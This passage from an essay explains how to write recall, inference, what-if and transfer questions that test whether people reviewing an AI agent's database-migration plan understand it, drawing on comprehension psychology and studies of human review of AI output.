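It is better to draw this map on paper than to keep it in one's head. Fletcher and Bloom calculated that a reader could notice 43%, 61% or 70% of the causal links in eight ten-sentence stories, depending on which of three rules determined what stayed in short-term memory. Even under the best rule, the reader would have to search their memory for the remaining links or miss them. The map should also be able to branch. *Network representations of causal relations in memory for narrative texts* (van den Broek and Lorch, 1993) found that people's memory for stories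 fitted a network rather than a single chain.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find, because people tend to leave out whatever is normally true. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) gives the example of a plane crash, where people call a faulty component the cause and gravity only a condition, although the crash required both. Someone writing a plan will similarly mention the copy but not that only the booking site uses the database. Trabasso's test doesn't separate causes from conditions, so it helps here too. For each step, one can ask what else, if false, would make it go wrong.

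Finally, the test writer can suppose that each step fails in turn and trace the consequences to the end of the plan. This should include failures that nobody notices, since those are the failures that later steps make worse.

### The map of the clinic's plan

| Step | Needs | Changes | Protects | If it fails unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 start the sync | A working connection between the servers | New bookings on the old server also reach the new one | The copy and the switch, against bookings made meanwhile | Bookings made during or after the copy may never reach the new server |
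| 22:05 copy the records | A running sync; time to finish by 01:30 | The new server gains the older bookings | The switch, against missing records | Older bookings vanish from the site at 02:00 and for good at 06:00 |
| 01:30 compare counts | A finished copy | Nothing on either server | The switch, but only if someone acts on the result | A shortfall goes unseen |
| 02:00 switch the site | Every booking on the new server; a running sync | New bookings go only to the new server | The site, against the deletion | The site stays on the old server; bookings made after 02:05 exist only there, and the deletion destroys them |
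| 02:05 stop the sync | No more bookings arriving at the old server | The servers are now separate | The new server, against later changes on the old one | Harmless, unless the sync also copies deletions |
| 06:00 delete the old database | A complete new server; no remaining use for the old one | Going back becomes impossible | Nothing | The old records remain and no bookings are lost |

A map-maker should also list the assumptions behind the plan:

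- The copy finishes before 01:30.
- Someone looks at the counts, and stops the move if they differ.
- Equal counts mean equal contents. This is false in general. Suppose that at 23:30, after the copy has passed her record, a patient moves her appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. If the sync carries only new bookings, the old server has her down for Thursday and the new one for Tuesday, and the counts still match.
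- Nothing except the booking site reads or writes the old database. A program that texts reminders to patients might read it, for example. From 02:00 the program would work from an ageing list, and at 06:00 it would stop working.
- Any serious fault on the new server shows itself before 06:00, which is probably before the receptionists have started work.

The map also needs a table that follows the bookings, because a list of steps doesn't make their fate obvious.

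| Booking made | How it reaches the new server | Also on the old server? | If the site goes back to the old server at 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22:00 | The copy | Yes | Still there |
| 22:00 to 22:05 | The sync; the copy then skips it | Yes | Still there |
| 22:05 to 02:00 | The sync | Yes | Still there |
| After 02:00 | The site writes it there | No | Missing |

The clinic can therefore go back until 06:00. It might lose nothing by going back at 02:10, but at 05:50 it would lose every booking patients had made in nearly four hours.

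### Where the correct answers come from

Every entry in the map is a claim that could be wrong, and a wrong entry can penalise a reviewer who is right.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) needed an answer key for code that didn't exist until their participants produced it. Fifty-four students each built a small web-page game with AI help, then answered 12 questions about their own code. For the recall questions, the correct answers were pieces of the student's files. For the others, the researchers wrote templates, such as one asking how a particular change to the code would affect the page, and an AI model filled them in for each student. A front-end engineer reviewed the templates, and one of the researchers tested the filled-in questions on five faulty and five perfect submissions. Two students also tried 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code.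 They got 38% right, where guessing would give 50%, so the wrong options weren't easy to spot.

In that study, a human expert vouched for the kind of question and the model only filled in the details. It helped that the researchers had designed the task and knew how a correct game behaved. Someone checking a plan for one night at one clinic has no such set of right and wrong examples.

**A human expert.** A database administrator who has done such moves before can say what a one-way sync does and how copies usually go wrong. Experts are also likely to bring in local knowledge. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers asked about the intent behind code more often than AI reviewers did, and more often pointed to things specific to the project. But an expert reading an agent's finished answers may simply agree with them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026)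 surveyed about 200 developers, of whom 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking AI code and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI code. So it is safer for the expert to write their own answers before seeing the agent's.

**The AI that wrote the plan.** The agent can explain what a step is meant to do, but it can't certify that the step will do it. If it wrongly assumed that the sync runs in both directions, it would write an answer key in which the clinic loses nothing by going back at 02:04, and Joel would lose marks for correctly saying that the bookings made since 02:00 would disappear. Even the agent's account of its intentions is uncertain. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI-written code, one reviewer complained that there was "no author intent to appeal to", and others said that the explanations and tests that came with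 the code needed checking themselves.

The agent is more useful for finding evidence. A developer quoted in *What Should I Do?* (2026) describes telling AI to show the source behind each claim so they know where in the code to look. The clinic could likewise ask the agent which setting makes the sync one-way, and then have a person open the file.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI reviewer and an AI critic examine a plan, and work begins only when both of them and the main agent agree. In each round, the reviewer and critic get the plan and the project's documents but have no memory of earlier rounds. This could catch steps in the wrong order or a count that nobody acts on. Their agreement is weaker evidence about anything missing from the documents, such as the reminder program, because none of the three would know about it.

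The evidence so far is a reason for caution. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that people write for AI agents. In 109 of 139 cases, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a human then caught. These reviews came from everyday use, so an AI set up specially for the task might do better. Disagreement between two AIs is probably more useful to the map-maker than agreement, because it shows which entries to check.

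The clinic could simulate the night on two spare servers with made-up bookings, adding one at 02:30, going back to the old server at 04:00 and checking what is missing. Staff can record that the booking disappears without understanding why. Simulation is especially useful for the last column of the map, because a technician can make each step fail in turn.

However, a rehearsal includes only what its builder thought to include. It can't show that nothing else uses the old database, because a builder who didn't know about the reminder program would have left it out. To check that, someone has to watch which programs connect to the real server for long enough to catch one that runs only once a month. A rehearsal with 200 bookings also won't show whether the real copy would finish by 01:30.

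### When nobody fully understands the plan

There may be no one who could check the whole map of a large plan, but it can still be checked entry by entry, with a note of who or what supports each one. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which compared written descriptions of software with the software itself, offers a model. Two language models proposed a label and a reason for each item in a sample. One researcher then checked the evidence in the code and made the final decision, and a second reviewer checked the labels. The researchers found 51 rules that the code was already breaking when they were written, so even a new description may need checking against the real system.

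At the clinic, an administrator could confirm how the sync works, the reception manager could confirm who uses the bookings, and a rehearsal could show what happens if the switch fails. But these separate checks don't test the whole plan. The administrator may know that the sync ignores changes to existing bookings, and the manager may know that patients often change theirs late at night, without either realising that some patients will arrive on the wrong day. The best protection is to rehearse the complete plan with realistic patients and have both people go through the bookings table together.

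If no one can support an entry, the map should list it as unknown, and nobody should score a reviewer on it. If nobody knows what else uses the old database, the clinic should postpone the deletion, because no answer from Marta or Joel will make it safe. When a reviewer's answer conflicts with the map, someone should recheck the entry before marking the answer wrong, since the reviewer may have found a fault in the plan that everyone else missed.

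## Inference questions: what follows from the plan but is not stated

A reviewer can answer some inference questions about the clinic's plan with a single step of reasoning, but has to mentally simulate half the night's work to answer others. The table sorts the questions by what the reviewer has to do.

| What the reviewer has to do | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Link two nearby lines | At 22:05, how could a record already be on the new server? | The sync has been copying new bookings there since 22:00 |
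| Link distant lines | Does the old server have a booking made at 02:30? | No. The site writes to the new server by then, and the sync copied only the other way |
| Explain a step | Why does the plan keep the old database until 06:00? | So that the clinic can go back to it if the new server fails |
| Predict what happens next | How will the two servers' lists compare at 05:00? | The new server will have bookings that the old one lacks |
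| Say what would happen if something changed | What if someone points the site back at the old server at 04:00? | Bookings made since 02:00 disappear from the site |

The what-if question in the last row keeps the same plan and clinic but changes one event. If it changed the job itself, for example by moving three databases at once, it would be a transfer question.

### What readers infer without a prompt

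In the early 1990s psychologists argued about how many of these inferences readers make on their own. *Inference During Reading* (McKoon and Ratcliff, 1992) proposed the minimalist hypothesis. It holds that readers automatically make only the inferences that rest on easily available information, from the text or from general knowledge, and those needed to make neighbouring statements fit together. On this view, someone reading the clinic's plan would work out that "there" means the new server, but might infer little else.

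Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, defended a constructionist theory, in which readers search for a meaning that holds together across the whole text as well as from one sentence to the next. Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019) describes readers as trying to answer "why" questions about what they read. They therefore infer the cause of an event and the larger goal behind an action, since both explain something in the text. The theory predicts that readers make few forecasts, because a forecast doesn't explain anything they have read so far.

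So the two sides would disagree about whether an ordinary reader of the plan wonders why the old database is kept until 06:00, but they would agree that this reader probably doesn't wonder what happens if the site goes back at 04:00.

In experiments described in *Superordinate Goal Inferences*, readers inferred the goal behind a character's action unprompted if they had enough time before the test, which supports the constructionist side. Even a long delay in such experiments is very short for someone reviewing a plan, so most reviewers have time to infer a step's purpose, but they may lack the knowledge. *Minimalism versus constructionism* calls the whole dispute a false dichotomy. It argues that even linking neighbouring statements can depend on a model of the situation, and that people who lack the necessary knowledge don't make the link as they read. A manager who doesn't know what a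 sync does may read "skipping any already there" without making the link. The published experiments don't easily settle the dispute because, as *Investigations of inferential processes in reading* (1993) complains, they differ so much in method and in the inferences they consider.

Both theories also allow for the reader's purpose. McKoon and Ratcliff thought that readers build deliberate inferences on top of the automatic ones, and Graesser and Kreuz (1993), in *A Theory of Inference Generation During Text Comprehension*, make the reader's goals one of the four ingredients of the constructionist theory. A reviewer looking for trouble in a plan may predict a great deal while reading, whereas one trying to clear a queue may predict nothing. An inference question asked afterward can't distinguish these two reviewers, because the question itself prompts the prediction. A right answer shows only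 that the reviewer can make the prediction when asked.

### Which inferences show a working model

The tester learns least from questions about links between nearby lines. Almost everyone makes these links, and a reviewer who misses one probably doesn't know what a sync is, which the tester could find out faster by asking directly.

Questions that link distant lines of the plan are more useful, since the reviewer has to combine two facts that are stated separately. Asking for explanations shows whether the reviewer knows what the steps are for, but it is easy to give one that sounds right, because "to be on the safe side" is a passable reason for nearly every step.

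A prediction question requires the reviewer to run the plan forward, but the plan already describes what will happen, so it often contains part of the answer. A what-if question asks about a situation the plan does not describe, so the reviewer cannot answer by repeating the plan. What-if questions are therefore probably the best single test of whether the reviewer has a working model of the plan.

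Anyone can invent endless what-if questions, and a reviewer may be fit to approve the clinic's plan without knowing what a flood in the server room would do. The plan map helps to choose which questions to ask. A step deserves a what-if question if an error there would send patients to appointments that the clinic has no record of, but not if it would only leave an unused database on a disk for another day.

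### Turning a recall question into an inference question

When asked the recall question "When is the old database deleted?", Marta answers "06:00" at once. To turn this into an inference question, a tester can start with why the time matters. According to the map, the clinic can't go back after the deletion. The tester can then ask about going back at a moment the plan has no line for, such as 04:00, when the site has moved and the sync has stopped but the old database still exists.

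The wording needs some care. "What would the clinic lose by going back to the old server at 04:00?" gives away half the answer with the word "lose". This version doesn't:

> At 04:00 the new server develops a fault, and a technician points the booking site back at the old server. Nobody changes anything else. What will a receptionist see in the booking list at 04:10?

Joel gave the model answer, which is that the list has every booking made before 02:00 but none made between 02:00 and 04:00, so a receptionist could give those patients' slots to someone else.

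A natural follow-up is, "Still nobody changes anything else. What happens at 06:00?" The correct answer is that the agent deletes the database the site is now using, along with every booking made since 04:00, because those bookings exist nowhere else. Marta can recite the deletion time, but to answer this question she has to work out what the deletion would destroy.

If there are too many reviewers for someone to read written answers, the 04:00 question also works as multiple choice if it asks about particular bookings. For example, Ana booked at 21:00, Ben at 23:00, Cara at 02:03 and Dev at 03:00. Whose bookings are in the list at 04:10?

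| Option | What the reviewer who picks it may believe |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Correct |
| All four | The two servers mirror each other all night |
| Ana, Ben and Cara | The sync copies in both directions until it stops at 02:05 |
| Only Ana | The site started using the new server when the move began at 22:00 |
| None of them | Copying a record removes it from the old server |

Each wrong option is the answer a reviewer would reach from a particular misunderstanding of the plan, so the clinic can use a mistake to infer what to explain. That inference can be wrong. Someone could choose Ana, Ben and Cara because they misremembered the time of the switch, even though they know that the sync goes one way. Asking for a one-sentence reason would usually clear this up. It also helps to ask a few people the open question first and use their mistakes as the wrong options, because a technician who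 makes up the options will leave out the errors that no technician would make.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A person who has never seen the plan can answer "Why does the plan compare record counts before it moves the site?", because any sensible person would check a copy before relying on it. That makes it a poor inference question, even though the plan doesn't give the reason.

Readers who have understood less are tempted to give answers of this kind. Carlson, van den Broek and McMaster (2022), in *Factors that influence skilled and less-skilled comprehenders' inferential processing*, asked 61 American schoolchildren "why" questions about stories, during reading and afterwards. Skilled comprehenders drew more inferences that connected parts of the story to the characters' goals, and their retellings contained more of the original story and less background knowledge. Adults reviewing plans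 differ greatly from nine-year-olds reading stories, but an answer drawn mostly from background knowledge can sound as fluent as one based on the plan.

The simplest safeguard is to give the questions to a few people who haven't read the plan, as Balepur and colleagues did with recall questions about code, and to drop or rewrite any that these people get right. A good rewrite makes the sensible general answer wrong for this plan. One such question is "At 01:30 the counts differ by 12. Which line of the plan stops the site from moving at 02:00?" No line does, but someone answering from general knowledge will say that the comparison stops it, because comparisons normally do. A check shouldn't consist entirely of such questions, or reviewers will learn that the pessimistic answer is always correct.

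Even the 04:00 question is open to this objection. A database administrator knows without reading the plan that going back to an old server leaves behind whatever the new one has received. The version with named patients is better in this respect, because she can't distinguish Cara from Ben without knowing when this site moved, or from Dev without knowing which way this sync ran.

The other failure is an inference so short that the textbase is enough to answer the question. "How long does the sync run?" counts as an inference question because "four hours and five minutes" never appears in the plan, but Marta can work it out by subtraction without knowing what a sync does. She can also answer "Which server does the site use at 03:00?", which only rewords the fourth line of the plan. Kintsch's question about the baby's purple blood had the same weakness.

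A question tests little inference if a reviewer can answer it by rewording one line of the plan or by joining two lines that share a term. For example, a reviewer can work out how long the sync runs by finding the two lines that contain "sync" and subtracting 22:00 from 02:05. A question about something no line mentions requires a longer inference: "A patient books at 02:03. Does the sync do anything with that booking?" The sync is still running then, but it does nothing with the booking, because the booking is on the new server and the sync copies only from the old one. The times are nearly the same as in the first question, but the reviewer now needs to know which way the copying goes.

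### Stopping the clock

Aviation researchers have a well-tested way to question people about a situation instead of a text. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of their surroundings, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things that matter, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. In the late 1980s she developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure it. The experimenter stops a flight simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the pilot questions at all three levels, such as where another aircraft is, whether it is a threat and where it is heading. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records.

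A plan reviewer has no screens to watch and nothing has happened yet, so the question writer chooses a moment in the plan to ask about. For example, a question might begin, "Suppose it is 03:00 and every step so far has gone as planned."

- **Perceive:** Which server is the booking site using? The new one.
- **Comprehend:** Do the two servers hold the same bookings? No, the old one lacks everything since 02:00.
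- **Project:** If patients go on booking and nobody steps in, will the difference be larger or smaller at 05:00? Larger.

A set like this shows how far a reviewer's understanding goes. Marta gets the perceiving question right, since perceiving a plan, unlike perceiving a cockpit, takes little more than remembering a line, but she may get no further. The levels build on one another, so a reviewer who fails only at projection has probably not thought about time, while one who fails at comprehension needs to go back to the sync.

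Critics of Endsley's technique point out that because it blanks the screens, it partly measures memory. Francis Durso and his colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the displays on and times the operator's answers. A reviewer answering inference questions about a plan can also keep the text in view, since no line of it contains the answer.

### Letting the reviewer say that the plan doesn't settle it

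So far every question has had a definite answer. Reviewers also need to notice when a plan leaves something open, and a recent experiment suggests that people are bad at this.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used a what-if question to test whether people understood explanations of an AI model's decisions. In their online study, 316 people looked at a model's scores for applicants seeking a higher credit card limit. Some saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. In one question, participants had to say whether the score would rise or fall if, for instance, the applicant's on-time payment rate increased and nothing else changed.

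People could work out the answer from the curves but not from the chart, because a higher payment rate might not raise the score even if the present rate lowered it. For people with the chart, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", an option offered with every question.

People with no further help usually missed it. On all the questions that their explanation could not answer, people with the chart gave the right response 28.7% of the time, and people with the curves 16.4%. On questions that the chart could answer, its readers scored 67.6%. The researchers had interviewed nine people before the online study and heard how the mistake happens. Four of them took a fact's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change it. One reasoned that the values must be low and needed to go up. The interviewees seldom concluded that the information was missing, and instead supplied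 their own assumption.

This can be corrected with practice. Another group practised with a chatbot that told them when their question went beyond the explanation, then showed them an explanation that could answer it. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about the chart and 60.6% of those about the curves. A third group, whose chatbot pointed out the limit but offered no other explanation, did worse than this group but better than people with no help.

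The clinic could ask, "After 06:00, will any other program at the clinic stop working?" The plan doesn't give enough information to answer this. A reviewer who says no has assumed, probably without noticing, that only the booking site reads the old database. Every question should include the option "the plan doesn't say", because including it only where it is correct would give the answer away. It should be wrong often enough that nobody can pass by always choosing it.

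### Assumption and what-if questions as prompts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on asking reviewers about an AI system's plan, but their aim was to find out whether questions make people think harder before accepting a plan. Designers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because the user must engage with them before continuing.

In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States worked through five writing tasks: a library notice, a report on reviews of a productivity app, a persuasive essay, the minutes of a city council and a news summary. For each task they saw a plan and a draft that the language model GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw that also appeared in the draft. The plan for the app report was to emphasise the positive comments, although many of the reviews were complaints. The plan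 for the council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant ones. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. They could earn a bonus for good feedback.

The groups differed only in those questions:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They picked at least one step and selected what it took for granted, from two options that GPT-4o had written, or wrote their own answer.
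- **What-if (50 people):** They chose the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.
- **Neither (60 people):** They clicked a button to proceed.

Ghosh and colleagues then read the feedback and coded whether each person had spotted the flaw, or had correctly found none. They counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance. The assumptions group overrelied least and the what-if group most. The difference between them was significant (p = 0.008) but small (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.19). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and people who had answered no questions. More of the assumptions group than of the no-question group revised their first rating of the work (p = 0.03), but a person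 can revise a rating in the wrong direction.

The paper's main claim is that assumption questions reduced overreliance most without adding to mental effort. Overall effort did not differ between the groups, which supports the claim about effort. The claim about overreliance is true only as a ranking.

A further analysis in the paper makes the ranking harder to trust. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues estimated that the assumptions group judged 33% of cases accurately, the group with both kinds of question 42%, the group with neither 52% and the what-if group 58%. This is the exact reverse of the raw order. The adjusted results also show people doing better on the flawed plans, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. Both reversals would occur if the statistical model had counted wrong judgements as right ones. Ghosh and colleagues don't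 mention this possibility, and they describe the two analyses as consistent.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that users found what-if questions more helpful, the opposite of what the overreliance figures suggest. The evidence for this is also weak. In the online ratings, people who got both kinds of question found them more helpful than people who got either kind alone, and the difference between assumption and what-if questions was not significant. In separate interviews, 12 people tried assumption questions, what-if questions and no questions, and six liked the assumption questions best while four liked the what-if questions best.

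The interviews suggest why what-if questions might work less well as prompts. One participant called them "more mental work than I expected". Others used them to double-check the plan's logic instead of tracing what a change would lead to. The design may also have contributed, because each person applied the what-if questions to one step of their own choosing, and nothing directed those who chose a sound step to the flawed one. People in the assumptions group looked at several steps on average, although they had to look at only one.

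Ghosh and colleagues did not try to measure understanding, so none of this counts against what-if questions as a test of it. Their questions had no right or wrong answers, and someone who typed "No impact" could move on to the next screen. The only direct question about understanding had people rate their own from one to five. The effort that made what-if questions tiring as prompts could help in a test, if the people who avoid it are the ones who can't do the reasoning. Writing tasks also differ from a database move, where one event leads to the next. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that what-if prompts may be more useful in programming and data analysis, when people are looking for ways that something could fail.

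With a plan map, the clinic could turn either kind of prompt into a question with a correct answer. For a what-if question, the map already lists what follows when each step fails. For an assumption question, the clinic could ask what the plan assumes when it deletes the old database at 06:00, and offer two options, "the sync has stopped" and "no other program uses the old database." The plan states the first at 02:05, so it isn't an assumption, but Marta might choose it because she remembers that line very well.

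## Transfer questions: using the plan's logic on a changed problem

Joel can answer an inference question, such as what happens to a booking made at 02:30, by following the booking from the site to the server. He doesn't have to put the reason into general terms. A transfer question gives the reviewer a different problem, so they have to work out what makes the clinic's plan safe in terms that don't depend on the clinic.

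The plan relies mainly on two principles that it doesn't state. As long as anyone still writes to the old server, their changes have to be copied to the new one, and nobody should delete the old copy while anything still depends on it. The plan includes only steps to start and stop a sync, and a deletion at 06:00.

### Tests of retention and tests of problem solving

Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist, has spent decades giving students two kinds of test on the same lesson. A retention test measures what they remember, and a transfer test measures whether they can apply the lesson to problems it didn't cover. His *Models for Understanding* (1989) reviewed 20 studies from his own laboratory, most of which used diagrams to help students understand an explanation.

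In two of the experiments, students read 1,200 words from an encyclopedia on how car brakes work. Some also saw four diagrams showing the parts and the chain of events from the pedal to the wheel, labelled in the same words as the text. In another experiment, students heard a short lecture on radar, and some first had a minute to look at a sheet of five small diagrams. The transfer tests included questions such as "What could be done to improve the reliability of brakes?"

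The table shows how the students with diagrams did, as a percentage above or below the score of the students without them.

| Test | Brakes, first experiment | Brakes, second experiment | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the main ideas | +46% | +23% | +57% |
| Memory for exact wording | −5% | −8% | −14% |
| Transfer problems | +61% | +65% | +83% |

The students with diagrams were much better at using the explanation and slightly worse at remembering its wording. Mayer argues that people who reorganise material around a model of how something works tend to forget its original form. A tester who measured only memory for wording would have concluded that the diagrams did harm.

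Recall of the main ideas rose along with transfer, so some recall questions are more informative than others. A tester probably learns more by asking which way the sync copies than by asking when it starts, though Marta knows both answers.

Percentages like these can mislead when the comparison group scores very low. In one experiment on the programming language BASIC, the gain on transfer problems was 460%, probably because the other students solved hardly any. A better measure is the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Mayer (2023), in *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, reports a median *d* of 1.35 on transfer tests, from 13 comparisons of lessons with words and graphics to lessons with words alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the graphics group would score higher than about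 91% of the other group. This is a very large effect, although these comparisons also come from Mayer and his colleagues.

Mayer uses "transfer" more broadly than the clinic would. One of his lessons explains how a tyre pump works, and students are then tested on troubleshooting one. That task is closer to the question about going back to the old server at 04:00 than to a question about somebody else's database. His results therefore support inference questions at least as well as they support transfer questions in the clinic's narrower sense.

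Kintsch's 1986 article *Learning from Text* attributes the difference between the two kinds of test to the distinction between a textbase and a situation model. One of his examples is the arithmetic word problem, in which a child has to work out who has what before doing the arithmetic.

Denise Cummins, Kintsch and two colleagues tested this with young schoolchildren in 1988. They found that wrong answers were often correct answers to a problem the child had misunderstood. For example, if Mary and John have five marbles altogether and Mary has three, a child who thinks "altogether" means "each" will say that John has five. The children also recalled the problems in ways that matched their mistakes.

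A reviewer can fail a transfer question in the same way, by solving a problem the tester didn't set, so it helps to have them first describe the new situation in a sentence.

### How far is far?

Transfer is near when the new situation closely resembles the old one, and far when the two seem unrelated. Psychologists have disagreed for a century about how often far transfer happens. Detterman (1993) argued that people do not regularly apply what they learn in one situation to another. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* lists this view alongside two others, that transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look and that the concept is unworkable.

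Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blame much of the dispute over transfer on researchers who compared unlike things without specifying what counted as near or far. They propose nine dimensions, three of which describe the content of the transfer: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether the researcher looks for a change in speed, accuracy or approach; and whether the person has to remember and recognise what to use or only carry it out. The other six describe the context. Here is how they apply to a reviewer who reads the clinic's plan and then answers a question about moving a laboratory's data.

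| Context | What can differ | Clinic's plan and laboratory question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Appointments, then test results; both involve moving data |
| Physical | The place | The same desk |
| Temporal | The time since learning | A few minutes |
| Functional | What the activity is for | Both are part of approving a plan |
| Social | Whether the person works alone | Alone both times |
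| Modality | Reading, speaking or doing | Both in writing |

Only the subject changes, and only slightly. By this standard, almost any question that fits into an approval check tests near transfer, though the laboratory question is farther than some others. Far transfer would be Joel remembering the stranded bookings a year later, when his sister moves house, and telling her to keep forwarding her post until the last sender has her new address.

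Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to summarize far transfer with a single effect size, because conditions vary so much. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but many important conditions remain untested.

A transfer question is much harder when the person has to recognise for themselves what to use. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thought of it unaided. About three in ten did after reading about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, and about three-quarters did when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help.

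An approval check always gives this hint, because a reviewer who has just read about the clinic's sync knows what the next question is likely to draw on. The hint makes the question a fairer test of what they understood, but it also means a right answer doesn't show that they would spot the connection in ordinary work.

### A near question and a farther one

The pharmacy from the list of question types can serve as a near problem, but the question has to change something that makes the memorised answer wrong. If Marta were only asked to order the steps for moving the pharmacy's stock list, she would get full marks by recalling the clinic's order, which is the same.

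> An all-night pharmacy moves its stock list using the clinic's six steps and times. The list has one line for each medicine, showing how many boxes are left, and each sale changes that number. The sync copies each new line that staff add. What, if anything, will be wrong with the list on the new server at 03:00?

Some of the stock counts on the new server will be too high. Suppose the copy reads the line for an antibiotic at 22:40, when 20 boxes are left, and staff sell three before 02:00. The new server still shows 20, because a sale changes an existing line and the sync copies only new lines. The comparison at 01:30 finds nothing wrong because both servers have the same number of lines. Marta might well say that the sync takes care of it.

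This question can also help a reviewer find cases the clinic's plan leaves out. A reviewer who sees the problem with the antibiotic may go back to the plan and wonder what happens if a patient moves her appointment from Tuesday to Thursday at 23:30, which the plan doesn't mention.

The farther question changes the structure of the move as well as the kind of record:

> A laboratory is moving its test results from an old server to a new one. Twelve machines write results straight to the old server, day and night. At 02:00 on Tuesday a technician can point nine of them at the new server. The other three must keep writing to the old one until 02:00 on Wednesday. The twelve machines can never all move at the same time. The laboratory wants to use the clinic's plan, starting at 22:00 on Monday. What has to change, and why?

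The sync must run until the last machine has moved, because until then those three machines' results can reach the new server only through the sync. With the clinic's margin of five minutes, it would stop at 02:05 on Wednesday. The deletion must also wait until after that move. Scheduling it for 06:00 on Wednesday would give the laboratory the same four hours to find a fault that the clinic had.

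Without the sentence about the twelve machines never moving together, a reviewer could sensibly suggest waiting a day and then using the clinic's plan unchanged, and the tester would have to mark that as correct.

### Scoring the laboratory question

The simplest scheme gives one mark for each change the reviewer proposes, if they also give a reason for it. "Wait longer before deleting anything" gets no mark by itself, because it is good advice for almost any plan.

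| Answer | What the laboratory would lose | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Good:** "Keep the sync going until the last three machines have moved, because it's the only thing getting their results across. Don't delete the old database before then, because they're still writing to it." | Nothing | 2 |
| **Partial:** "Leave the deletion until Wednesday morning, because three machines are still using the old database." | All that the three machines write from 02:05 on Tuesday until they move | 1 |
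| **Memorised:** "Start the sync, copy the records, compare the counts, move the machines at 02:00, stop the sync at 02:05 and delete the old database at 06:00." | All that the three machines write from 02:05 on Tuesday until someone notices | 0 |

The memorised answer describes the clinic's plan perfectly. It replaces "site" with "machines" throughout, and a hurried marker might mistake that for an adaptation.

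The partial answer earns one mark, even though it loses nearly a day of results, because this reviewer has noticed that three machines still depend on the old server. They have only failed to ask where the machines' results go after the sync stops, which somebody can explain in a minute. The opposite partial answer, which extends the sync but leaves the deletion at 06:00 on Tuesday, also earns one mark. A reviewer who gives this answer has followed the results but has not noticed that the machines need somewhere to write them.

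If the reviewer states in a sentence which machines are writing where on Tuesday afternoon, the tester can tell either gap from a simple misreading. A reviewer who thinks all twelve have moved by then has solved the wrong problem, like the child with the marbles, and should get another try.

A database administrator might instead ask whether each server numbers its own results. If so, a result from one of the nine machines could get the same number on the new server as a result from one of the three. This is a real danger that the laboratory would want to hear about, but she knows it from her work with databases and could have raised it without reading the clinic's plan.

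### Whose knowledge does the score measure?

The main difficulty with transfer questions in an approval check is that the answers also depend on the reviewer's experience. An experienced reviewer can answer correctly without using the plan, and an inexperienced one can answer wrongly despite understanding it well.

A clinic manager may know exactly what happens to every booking and still struggle with a question about laboratory machines. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes students who learned a concept but don't realise that it applies in a new setting, and others who see that it applies but struggle to use it. A teacher who sees only the wrong answer can't tell these students from those who never learned the concept. Likewise, the clinic can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether its manager didn't understand the plan or understood it but didn't apply it to the machines.

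Expertise causes the opposite error. Mayer's transfer tests worked so well partly because his review covers only students who knew little about the subject, so most of what the tests measured had to come from the lesson. In the studies that also tested high-aptitude students, seeing the diagrams gave those students no advantage on transfer problems. Mayer suggests that they already had their own models or could build them quickly. A tester who looked only at their scores could not tell which of them had seen the diagrams.

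Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that a reviewer understands the clinic's plan. How far a single answer should shift that estimate depends on the probability *p* that someone who understands the plan gets the question right, and the probability *q* that someone who doesn't understand it gets the question right. The estimate becomes *p* / (*p* + *q*) after a right answer and (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p* − *q*) after a wrong one.

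| Reviewer and question | Right if they understand the plan (*p*) | Right if they don't (*q*) | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, pharmacy question | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Manager, laboratory question | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Administrator, laboratory question | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

The tester learns almost nothing about whether the administrator has read the clinic's plan properly when she gets the laboratory question right, or about the manager when he gets it wrong. The pharmacy question is a much better test of the manager because he can answer it if he understands the plan and probably can't if he doesn't.

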